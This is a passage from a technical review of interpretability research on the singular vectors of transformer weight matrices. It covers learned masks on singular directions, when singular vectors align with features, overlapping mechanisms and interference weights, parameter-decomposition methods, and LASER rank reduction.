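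Random signals control for size but not for the choice of basis. The comparisons with ACC and with methods that swap the activations of model components between prompts don't replace the singular vectors with another basis either. A simple control would be to rotate the u directions at random within their 64-dimensional subspace and rerun the trace, which would give the same number of candidates and equally exact scores. If the circuits became larger or less readable, that would be good evidence for singular directions.

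### Masking singular directions

ACC++ selects directions for one prompt at a time, while Ahmad and colleagues learned which directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They gave every singular term in the QK, OV and MLP matrices a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original, with a penalty on the sum of the masks. In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask below 1 replaced part of the direction's input with its value from a slightly altered prompt. In the QK matrices, it scaled the term down.

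The masks covered about 37,000 directions in total. Ahmad and colleagues used two tasks besides the indirect-object task. In one, the model completes a year so that it is later than another year. In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. Exact match is how often the masked model's top prediction was the same as the original model's.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked (original) | Exact match |
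|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7%, about 3,200 | 70% (79%) | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8%, about 1,800 | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2%, about 1,200 | 75% (77%) | 86% |

A small share of the directions thus preserves much of the behavior, though 3,200 is still a lot for someone to interpret. The match on the year task is low partly because many different completions are correct.

Ahmad and colleagues report that different directions in the same head have different functions. In mover head 9.6, one direction separates names from verbs, another highlights names, and the strongest picks out the first token of the prompt. A direction with a large singular value didn't necessarily have a role in the task. In head 11.7, the strongest output direction corresponds to words such as "herself" and "her," but its activation was almost the same for male and female names, and its mask was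 close to zero.

They also replaced the activations of the pronoun directions with their average for the other gender. With the singular values unchanged, this switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he." The second figure rose to 67% when they doubled the singular values and to 100% when they multiplied them by five. The directions clearly influence the pronoun, but fully controlling it both ways required signals much stronger than the model's own.

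Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks preserve predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values or using a "random SVD" baseline, but their tables don't include the figures. An optimized selection should beat an unoptimized one in almost any basis, so it would be more informative to compare against equally sparse masks trained on a rotated basis or on individual neurons. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the singular vectors fixed may limit what the masks can express.

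### MLP directions and other bases

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* calls its pairs of MLP directions detector–effector units, because the detector's response determines how strongly the effector contributes to the output. The method needs no training, and in GPT-2 models it identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate network to interpret the model, such as sparse autoencoders.

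The paper also emphasizes that the units stay faithful to the original weights. That can't show that singular directions are the right units, because any exact decomposition is faithful to the weights, including the division of an MLP into its neurons. Individual neurons are a serious alternative. Franco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues in which MLP neurons formed a sparse basis suitable for tracing circuits.

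Manvi and Tajreen compared equal numbers of directions from different bases in Gemma-2-2B. One set came from the SVD of the whole matrix, another from separate SVDs of blocks of columns, and a third from individual columns, which in an MLP output matrix are the directions that single neurons write. For each direction, they measured the average share of the matrix's output, in squared length, that lies along it, and subtracted the share for a random direction.

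| Matrix and layer | Blocks | Whole matrix | Single columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| MLP output, layer 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| MLP output, layer 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Attention output, layer 12 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that one SVD of the whole matrix summarizes its output worse than separate blocks do. But the measure favors blocks, because directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same part of the output several times. Singular vectors of the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 1. With the default 36 directions for an MLP output matrix, their average share can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. An average of 0.122 over 36 directions is possible only with a lot of overlap.

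At layer 12, the 36 singular directions of the whole MLP matrix together account for about half of the output, far more than random directions would. But a direction can account for much of a layer's output and still have little effect on the answer. A fairer comparison for tracing would use the same number of orthogonal directions from each basis and measure how well they preserve the model's predictions.

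## When should a singular vector coincide with a feature?

An attention head's singular vectors are orthogonal to one another, but features in superposition can't all be orthogonal. Yet several methods, including circuit tracing, assume that the features a head uses lie along its singular vectors. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues argue that this happens because training turns a head's singular vectors toward the features it uses, and also moves those features until they are orthogonal to the other features.

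### A small model with known features

We cannot directly observe a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues built a two-part toy model whose features are visible parameters.

The first is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then recover it. Each feature has a direction in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. A token is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength that is often zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. If the columns of W are the directions and the vector f contains the strengths, the token is r = Wf. The autoencoder estimates the strengths as ReLU(Wᵀr + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned constant for each feature.

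The second part is an attention head with QK matrix Ω, which scores pairs of tokens by rᵀΩs. Franco and colleagues choose which pairs of features should attract attention and how strongly, and train the head to match the resulting attention weights. The total loss is

L = L_reconstruction + λ L_attention

so training adjusts the features and the head together.

In one run, 20 features shared 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, they settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. The researchers then added a head that should attend when the attending token has feature 0 and the other token has feature 1. After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose left singular vector matched feature 0 and whose right singular vector matched feature 1. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, so the remaining 18 shared eight dimensions.

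A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, with target strengths ranging from 7 to 26. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target strengths. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first, after about 1,500 training steps, and the second by about step 4,000. Alignment also appeared with other random seeds, head sizes and values of λ, but not when each feature was present in less than about 4% of tokens.

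The unequal target strengths matter because two orthogonal pairs with the same strength would give Ω two equal singular values, and neither pair would then need to match individual singular vectors.

### The theorem for one pair

To explain the first run, Franco and colleagues hold the features fixed and train only the head. Let x₁ and y₁ be the features it should detect in the attending and attended tokens. Let X and Y be the matrices whose columns are all the features that can appear in each, with Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. If features appear independently and equally often, these matrices are the covariances of the tokens, up to a constant factor. The theorem gives the trained matrix as

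Ω* = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors lie along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Each entry of XᵀΩY is the score for one pair of features. Ideally, the entry for x₁ and y₁ would be 1 and all others 0, but with more features than dimensions, usually no Ω achieves this exactly. The least-squares solution satisfies Σ_XΩΣ_Y = x₁y₁ᵀ, and solving for Ω gives the formula with α = 1.

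Franco and colleagues use this matrix to generate the target attention, then prove that training on unlimited data recovers it. Two sets of scores give the same attention weights only if they differ by a constant, so the difference between any two keys' scores must be the same in both sets. If Ω produces the target attention, then rᵀ(Ω − Ω*)(sⱼ − s₁) must be zero for every choice of tokens. The tokens vary in all directions, so Ω must equal Ω*.

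The rank-one form is thus part of the target. The paper's informal version of the theorem instead describes a target score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. In general, no Ω can produce these scores, and the proof doesn't cover training on them. The toy runs are better evidence here, because their targets depend directly on the features' strengths.

### When alignment is exact

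The inverse covariance in the formula keeps features that overlap with the relevant one from affecting the head's score. For example, suppose the attending token can contain only x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75). Rescaled to length 1, the singular vector is (0.8, −0.6). It is perpendicular to x₂, so x₂ doesn't affect the score, but it is 37 degrees from x₁. If the cosine similarity between the two features were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the singular vector's cosine similarity to x₁ would fall from 0.8 to 0.44.

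The singular vector in this example detects x₁ well, but it differs from the direction that represents x₁. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X gives (0.8, 0), which points along x₁ again. Neuroscientists make a similar correction when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, because a decoder can put weight on a source that carries no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. For a language model, the correction requires an estimate of the feature covariance.

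No correction is necessary if the features are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in all directions. Then Σ_X = aI and Σ_Y = bI for some numbers a and b, where I is the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

Ω* = (α/ab) x₁y₁ᵀ

so the singular vectors match the features exactly. Isotropic features don't have to be orthogonal. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have Σ_X = 1.5I, so a head that detects one of them has a singular vector exactly along it. Superposition therefore doesn't rule out alignment for a single pair. More generally, alignment is exact whenever x₁ is an eigenvector of Σ_X and y₁ is an eigenvector of Σ_Y. This includes any feature that is orthogonal to all the others.

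A second theorem covers features that are almost isotropic, meaning that Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) with a small E_X, for N features in D dimensions. It bounds the angle between a feature and the corresponding singular vector using the spectral norms of E_X and the matching E_Y. If the two norms are equal, the bound is informative only when they are below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated E_X for GPT-2 small, using directions from sparse autoencoders in place of the true features, and found norms from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that model. A norm of 10 means that one direction has 11 times the average share of the features' squared length.

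To test whether alignment could still occur outside the theorem's range, Franco and colleagues stretched the toy model's features along a random direction by amounts similar to those in GPT-2. They then froze the features and trained only the head, on four pairs. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. They call this good alignment, but a random direction in 10 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.61 among ten orthogonal vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably.

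### Why features become orthogonal

Several features can match the singular vectors of one matrix only if they are nearly orthogonal. A third theorem gives a reason for them to become orthogonal. It assumes that a first pair, x₁ and y₁, is already aligned and that Ω is fixed, while a second pair can still move. The loss is the attention error plus a penalty of (λ/2)(y₂·y₁)² for overlap between the two key-side features. If some y₂ orthogonal to y₁ achieves the lowest possible attention error, then y₂ must be orthogonal to y₁ in the best solution, because any overlap would add to the penalty without reducing the error.

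The penalty stands in for the reconstruction loss, since overlapping features are harder to recover from their sum. Reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because in the run without a head, where it was the only objective, every feature ended up with a partner in the opposite direction. Such a partner's presence in a token would cancel the feature the head detects, so the attention loss probably also helps push the other features away.

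Language models have no reconstruction term in their loss. Predicting the next token may create similar pressure against overlapping features, because overlap would blur information that later layers need. The strength of that pressure can't be measured in the toy model.

Franco and colleagues also used the toy model to test a head with too few dimensions, giving a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs of features to detect. The strongest pairs each had their own singular vector, but the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value, where the head could confuse features from different pairs.

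### A prediction for real models

The features of a real model are unknown, so researchers can't compare singular vectors with them. Franco and colleagues instead test a consequence of alignment, which they call sparse attention decomposition. The SVD splits the attention score between two tokens into a sum of terms. If each relevant feature lies along one singular vector, and the two tokens contain only a few relevant features, only a few of these terms should be large.

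They apply it to relative attention, a measure that Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define as a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens the head could attend to. To measure sparsity, they take the terms v of this difference and calculate

S = (mean of |v|)² / (mean of v²)

S is 1 if all terms are equally large and 1/n if only one of n terms is nonzero. For terms of 6, 1, 1 and 0, S is 4/9.5, or about 0.42.

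The main test used 12 heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the indirect-object task. The researchers gave one prompt to versions of the model saved throughout training. The average S fell as training progressed, much as in the toy model, although some heads became much sparser than others. The decline disappeared in a control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

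This control rules out a few large singular values as the cause of the sparsity. The largest terms in Pythia often came from some of the smallest singular values, which also counts against that explanation. However, rotating the vectors while keeping the singular values produces a different matrix, whose terms no longer add up to the head's real score. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the SVD with other exact ways of splitting the same score.

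Franco and colleagues also found the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention. This number was typically one to four in Pythia, and it was also small for most heads in GPT-2 across 128 prompts. Franco and Crovella used the same counting rule in 2024, so the small counts are again weak evidence. The drop in S compared with the rotated control is stronger evidence.

The 2024 counts differ between heads in ways that fit the heads' functions. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used a single term, and inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that must compare two tokens along many directions. The counts were also small on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

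### How much the prediction supports alignment

Alignment between singular vectors and features would produce sparse terms, but sparse terms could also arise without it. Singular vectors often line up with principal components of the activations, as Staats and colleagues found in other transformer matrices. If two tokens have large components along only a few of these directions, their score will be sparse whether or not the directions represent anything in particular. Random rotation would remove this sparsity too. Franco and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that some singular vectors follow directions that are merely overrepresented among the features.

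A lack of sparsity wouldn't refute alignment either, since a head may respond to many features at once. The result in Pythia makes alignment more plausible, particularly because sparsity develops during training as the toy model predicts. But it doesn't identify any feature, so claims about a specific singular vector need separate evidence.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used a language model to describe the top three singular vectors of every attention head in Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, the second pair of QK singular vectors responded to words about festivals on one side and to months and holidays on the other. Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween." Many descriptions scored highly at predicting which text would activate a vector, while many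 others scored zero. Cho and colleagues reject the high scores as proof that the vectors are meaningful, because the same method can produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

### Where real heads differ from the toy model

The toy model assumes that each feature is a single direction. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions some features occupy in Llama 3.1-8B. They averaged the products of queries and keys over cases where a chosen property matched, subtracted the average over cases where it didn't, and took the SVD of the difference. Categories such as fruits or animals each occupied one dimension. When the model had to recall which object was in which box, the order of the objects usually occupied two or three dimensions, and their identity nine or ten.

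A feature with several dimensions can still lie in the span of several singular vectors, but no single vector would represent it. Lee and colleagues derived their directions from queries and keys produced by running the model, not from the weights alone. Comparing these directions with the singular vectors of the same heads' QK matrices would test alignment more directly than sparsity does.

Real models also have many heads, and nobody specifies what each should detect. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that several feature pairs in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to the same attention score. When the model continued "Aunt Mary" with "Sue," one pair matched "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary," and another matched features for names of aunts and uncles. The heads also tended to attend to names in general.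 The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change how it completed a similar prompt. If many heads jointly detect a feature, no single head needs a singular vector that matches it.

Finally, the alignment theorem assumes unlimited training data. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba et al., 2025) analyzes a simplified single head trained on limited synthetic data and predicts isolated outliers as well as low-rank structure. The predicted spectra still qualitatively resemble those of more realistic transformers.

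## Why can the singular vectors of a single matrix mislead about mechanisms?

A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that does one identifiable job, such as detecting city names. The alignment theorem covers an attention head that detects a single pair of features, but most matrices probably contain many mechanisms. The SVD describes them all with orthogonal directions, even when the mechanisms are not orthogonal. It also uses only the matrix, leaving out the inputs, the nonlinearities and the rest of the network. Small examples show how each of these limitations can mislead an analyst.

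### Overlapping mechanisms

Suppose a layer has one neuron that detects city names and another that detects country names. The city feature is the direction (1, 0) and the country feature is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Each neuron's weight vector is its feature direction, so the weight matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). W is the sum of two rank-one mechanisms of equal strength, and their outputs are orthogonal because they go to different neurons.

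The singular values of W are 1.26 and 0.63. The term with the larger singular value responds to the sum of the two features and activates both neurons equally. The other term responds to their difference, raising one neuron and lowering the other. An analyst might label these terms "places" and "city versus country." Although both labels describe W accurately, neither term is one of the mechanisms.

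The difference matters when the analyst deletes something. Suppose each neuron subtracts 0.6 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. This threshold stops a city name from activating the country neuron through the overlap. The table shows the outputs of the city and country neurons, in that order.

| What is removed | Input: a city name | Input: a country name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
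| City mechanism | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Country mechanism | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Larger singular term | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Smaller singular term | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |

Removing a mechanism disables one detector and leaves the other intact, while removing either singular term breaks both.

When the two mechanisms differ in strength, the singular vectors closely match only the stronger one. If the city mechanism is three times as strong, the top input singular vector is only 3 degrees from the city feature. The other input singular vector must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is still 40 degrees from the country feature.

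We can't tell from W alone whether the city and country detectors are the real mechanisms, because a layer built from a "places" mechanism and a "city versus country" mechanism could have exactly the same weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that a matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses.

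### More features than dimensions

Suppose three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a matrix multiplies each of them by 5. That matrix is 5I, where I is the identity. Its two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors, and at most one of the three features can lie along them. Even if the singular values differed, the SVD would give only two directions in the plane, too few for three features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason why researchers moved to methods that can find more directions than dimensions.

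Allowing three directions doesn't solve the problem. If we write 5I as the sum of three equal rank-one parts, each of which reads and writes along one feature, each part must have a strength of 10/3. When the input is a single feature, that feature's own part returns only 10/3 times the feature, and the remaining 5/3 comes from the parts for the two absent features. Parts with a strength of 5 would each return 5 times their own feature, but they would add up to 7.5I. It seems more sensible to treat this matrix as one mechanism that multiplies everything by 5.

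Overlap can also make weights misleading when the features are already known. In the city and country example, W connects the city feature to the country neuron with a weight of 0.6, although the ideal weight is zero. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. These weights affect the network's output but serve no purpose, and they exist only because features share dimensions.

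Ignoring small weights doesn't reliably remove interference. If the country mechanism were three times as strong, the interference weight would be 1.8, larger than the intended weight of 1 between the city feature and its neuron. Keeping only the larger singular term of the original W doesn't help either, because it raises the interference weight from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the intended weight from 1 to 0.8.

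Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The intended weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

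A more principled test is to delete each connection and measure whether the loss gets worse, but the number of connections to test grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and they aren't sure that interference can be ignored, since it may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a network fail.

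### The same behavior with a different spectrum

Like value and output weights, query and key weights can change together without affecting their product, W_QᵀW_K. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M leaves this product unchanged. Suppose a head has two dimensions, and the singular values of its query and key weights are all 1. Multiplying one row of the query weights by 10 and dividing the matching row of the key weights by 10 doesn't affect the head's behavior. But the singular values of the query weights become 10 and 1, and their stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01.

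Rotary position encoding allows fewer of these changes. For tokens τ positions apart, the head uses W_QᵀR_τW_K, where R_τ rotates pairs of coordinates, each pair at its own speed. The head's behavior stays the same at every distance only if M commutes with all of these rotations (the order of multiplication doesn't matter). M can therefore rotate or scale each pair as a whole, but it can't stretch one coordinate of a pair or mix different pairs. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces M's free parameters from 4,096 to 64. If the two coordinates in the example above formed a pair, that change would not be allowed, but it would be possible to multiply both query rows by 10 and divide both key rows by 10.

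In practice, weight decay removes much of this freedom by keeping the two factors nearly balanced, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in Llama 2. In a perfectly balanced head without rotary encoding, the singular values of each factor are the square roots of the product's singular values.

Layer normalization has a learned scale for each coordinate of the residual stream, which also makes it possible to change the weight matrices without changing the model's output. Multiplying one scale by 4 cancels out if we divide the corresponding column of every matrix that reads the scaled coordinate by 4, but the division changes the singular values and vectors of all those matrices.

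### Directions that do nothing

Even the largest singular term adds nothing to the output when the inputs have no component along its input direction, as in the earlier example where every input was a multiple of (1, −1). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite this as one reason a network doesn't use all its parameters on every input.

A direction with a large singular value may be inactive on the inputs an analyst is studying. A term that responds only to Korean text, for example, does nothing on an English prompt, however large its singular value. Training is unlikely to create a large singular value along a direction that no input occupies, because the gradient changes a matrix only along directions that occur in its inputs.

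Even a direction present in every token can have no effect on a head's attention pattern, because softmax cancels any term that adds the same amount to every score.

### Mechanisms spread over heads and layers

The SVD of one head's QK matrix can show only that head's part of a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a language model with four layers and six heads per layer. One head in the second layer put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in that layer also favored recent tokens. They traced this behavior to an interaction between a rank-one part of the layer's query weights and a rank-one part of its key weights, each spread across several heads. Deleting the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query parts changed it very little.

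These heads mostly read from different subspaces of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads could let the layer copy more information than one head can. An analyst who decomposed each head separately would find several partial copies of one attention pattern and might count them as separate mechanisms.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) looked for structure across matrices in models that had learned an algorithm. Keeping only 64 singular terms of the change in each weight matrix gave accuracies from 3% to 87%, depending on weight decay. The paper also tested a joint SVD, in which each row is one matrix's change flattened into a vector. At half of full rank, accuracy was 1% to 11%. But this joint SVD can reduce the number of terms needed only if the changes in different matrices resemble one another entry by entry, so its failure is weak evidence about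 whether mechanisms extend across matrices.

### Correcting for scale and data

Some of these problems have simple solutions. Decomposing the QK matrix instead of its factors removes the effect of rescaling queries and keys, and folding the normalization scales into the weights removes the other freedom. Weighting a matrix by its typical inputs, as in the whitening step used for compression, corrects for directions that those inputs rarely use.

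Weighting by the data doesn't separate overlapping mechanisms, though. Suppose the city and country features vary independently and by equal amounts. The weighted version of W then has singular values of 1.6 and 0.4, and its output directions are still the sum and difference of the two neurons. The ratio between the singular values grows from 2 to 4, so the "places" term looks even more important.

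This happens because the weighting uses only the covariance of the inputs. The covariance would be the same if the model's true features were the sum and difference of the city and country directions, with suitable strengths. The two cases differ because a text often mentions a city without a country, or the reverse. A method needs information about which features occur separately in order to find the mechanisms.

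### Contrastive covariances

Comparing cases that differ in only one chosen property can supply that information. Lee and colleagues used this method to measure how many dimensions features occupy in Llama 3.1-8B. They first tested it on toy attention heads that had to find an item matching a query on two hidden properties. They paired each query with one key that matched on the chosen property and one that didn't, keeping the other property the same in both keys. Subtracting the average for the non-matching pairs from the average for the matching pairs gives a contrastive matrix, in which everything unrelated to the chosen property cancels. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of this matrix's squared norm estimates how many dimensions the property has, and the corresponding singular vectors give its query and key subspaces.

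The method recovered the correct number of dimensions when the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces had a much smaller effect. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, it stored them in superposition and the estimates became unreliable.

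The method also finds only properties that a person thought to test, and the model may divide them differently. In the toy task, heads with enough dimensions split a property into independent parts, although the researchers had defined it as one unit. The scaling problem can also affect the estimates, because rescaling queries and keys in opposite ways preserves the rank of the contrastive matrix but can change its singular values, and therefore the 99% count.

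### Learning components that sum to the weights

A more ambitious approach is to learn the mechanisms without naming them in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original weights. Each component must be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including features in superposition and functions computed across several layers.

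Each of those components was as large as the whole network, which made the method computationally demanding. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead uses rank-one parts of single matrices. These parts don't have to be orthogonal, and a matrix can have more of them than its rank. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this method to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model.

In their version, a second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training weakens or removes the unimportant parts in many combinations and penalizes any resulting change in the model's predictions. Some combinations are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties favor parts that are important on as few tokens as possible.

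In the city and country example, this procedure should select the mechanisms over the singular terms. When the input is a city name, weakening or removing the country mechanism doesn't change the output, so only one part is important. With the SVD, both terms are needed for either kind of input.

An example from the language model shows why the combinations matter. After "The princess lost," the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Keeping only six parts raises this to 90%, so they appear to be the whole mechanism, but the probability drops below 0.05% when the adversarial search partly restores other parts. A set of 150 parts keeps it at 44% under the same kind of test. The six parts are enough to produce the answer but not to suppress the other computations that would change it.

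The finished decomposition has about 10,000 parts, of which 205 are important for an average token. The SVDs of the same 24 matrices would have up to 18,432 terms in total, so the learned decomposition is smaller, even though it was allowed more parts than that. It is also less accurate. Randomly weakening its unimportant parts raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model reached after 27% of its training.

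Removing the supposedly unimportant parts is also not always safe. Strengthening the adversarial search from 20 steps to 320 raises the divergence from the original predictions from 0.83 to 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness could rule out good decompositions, because an adversary can exploit interference between unused parts.

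It's unclear how well the method works on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a judge model four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge picked correctly 20% and 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For parts found with their own method, it picked correctly 62% and 57% of the time. That method learns features of the activations together with the weight components, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output on real inputs.

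This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the earlier method, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to decompose all the matrices of their model together. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, so their components may describe what a matrix does on typical inputs without being parts of the matrix. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed in another way, by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

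### What adding up to the weights assumes

Methods that require the components to sum to the weights assume that mechanisms combine by addition and that each one still works when the others are removed. The three features under 5I don't fit this assumption. In a simpler example from Olah and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Adding a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two than their sum. Here the shared weight could be called a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural when features overlap only partly. Nonlinearities can also break the assumption, because removing one input to a neuron changes how much the others must contribute to activate it.

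The approach also assumes that each input needs only a few mechanisms, and that rank and frequency of use are good measures of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a component's computation is. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers haven't yet tested whether these methods separate intended connections from interference in a network where both are known.

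### Comparing learned components with the SVD

Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to an SVD that allows more terms than the matrix's rank and groups weights by their effects on the output. But they compared its results with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers, rather than with singular vectors. Cao and colleagues describe earlier SVD work as limited in interpretability, but their experiments don't include SVD either. A direct numerical comparison with singular vectors seems to be missing.

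*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) is the closest study, though it concerns activations instead of weights. It trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and compared the 82,525 learned features with the top 50 singular directions in each of 18 layers. Only 189 features, or 0.2%, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of these directions.

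This percentage exaggerates the mismatch. At most two mutually orthogonal features can be that close to the same direction, so if the features were roughly orthogonal, 50 directions in each of 18 layers could match only about 1,800 of them, or 2%. A fairer test for weights would take equal numbers of singular terms and learned parts from the same matrix and measure how many of each it takes to preserve the model's predictions on a given input.

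## What happens to a model's knowledge when small singular values are removed?

Deleting part of a weight matrix and rerunning the model shows directly what that part contributes. Most researchers who delete small singular values want to compress the model without changing its answers. Others want to improve its answers, because a language model sometimes answers more questions correctly after losing 99% of the singular values in one of its matrices.

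### How LASER works

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced this second use with a method called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). Each intervention specifies a type of matrix (such as the MLP input), a layer, and the fraction ρ of the matrix's full rank to keep. LASER then replaces that matrix with its best approximation of the chosen rank, without retraining.

Sharma and colleagues made these choices by trying the options on 20% of a labeled dataset, keeping the most accurate one, and testing it on the other 80%. The main search covered only MLP matrices, which gives about 500 options for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The table shows accuracy before and after the chosen truncation.

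| Dataset and task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: recall a fact | 17.3 → 19.3% | 13.1 → 24.0% | 35.6 → 37.6% |
| HotPotQA: answer open questions | 6.1 → 6.7% | 19.6 → 19.5% | 16.5 → 17.2% |
| FEVER: judge a claim true or false | 50.0 → 52.3% | 50.2 → 56.2% | 59.3 → 64.5% |
| Bios Gender: infer gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7% | 70.9 → 97.5% | 75.5 → 88.4% |
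| Bios Profession: infer profession | 64.5 → 72.5% | 75.6 → 82.1% | 85.0 → 86.7% |
| TruthfulQA: judge an answer true or false | 56.2 → 56.2% | 54.9 → 55.6% | 50.5 → 56.2% |
| Epistemic Reasoning: does one sentence follow from another? | 37.1 → 41.8% | 37.1 → 38.3% | 44.8 → 63.4% |
| WikidataQA: complete a fact | 28.0 → 30.7% | 51.8 → 65.9% | 59.5 → 62.0% |

The average gain was 8.2 percentage points for GPT-J, 6.2 for Llama 2 and 3.3 for RoBERTa. Truncating several layers of GPT-J instead of one raised its CounterFact accuracy further, to 29.2%.

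### Where the gains arise, and for which facts

In GPT-J, truncating the MLP matrices of early layers made CounterFact answers worse, while truncating them from about layer 20 onward made answers better. Attention matrices could lose most of their rank with little effect on the answers. The best setting for CounterFact kept 1% of the rank of the last layer's MLP input matrix, or about 40 of 4,096 singular terms. Llama 2 also did best with cuts in late layers, but five of RoBERTa's eight best settings were in the first four of its 12 layers.

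The 40 remaining terms are far fewer than the matrix's effective rank, as calculated with the entropy-based measure that Garbers and Oh also used. LASER therefore removes much more than the negligible singular values.

GPT-J's training data is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often each fact's subject and answer appear together in it. The facts that GPT-J got right only after truncation were mostly rare ones. Among questions it already got right, truncation also raised the share it answered correctly in every paraphrase by about 25 percentage points.

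Sharma and colleagues then kept only the terms with small singular values. On the questions where LASER had corrected the model's answer, the full model had usually answered with a common word such as "the" or "of." With only the small terms, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They hypothesize that the matrix stores several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word when all the terms are present.

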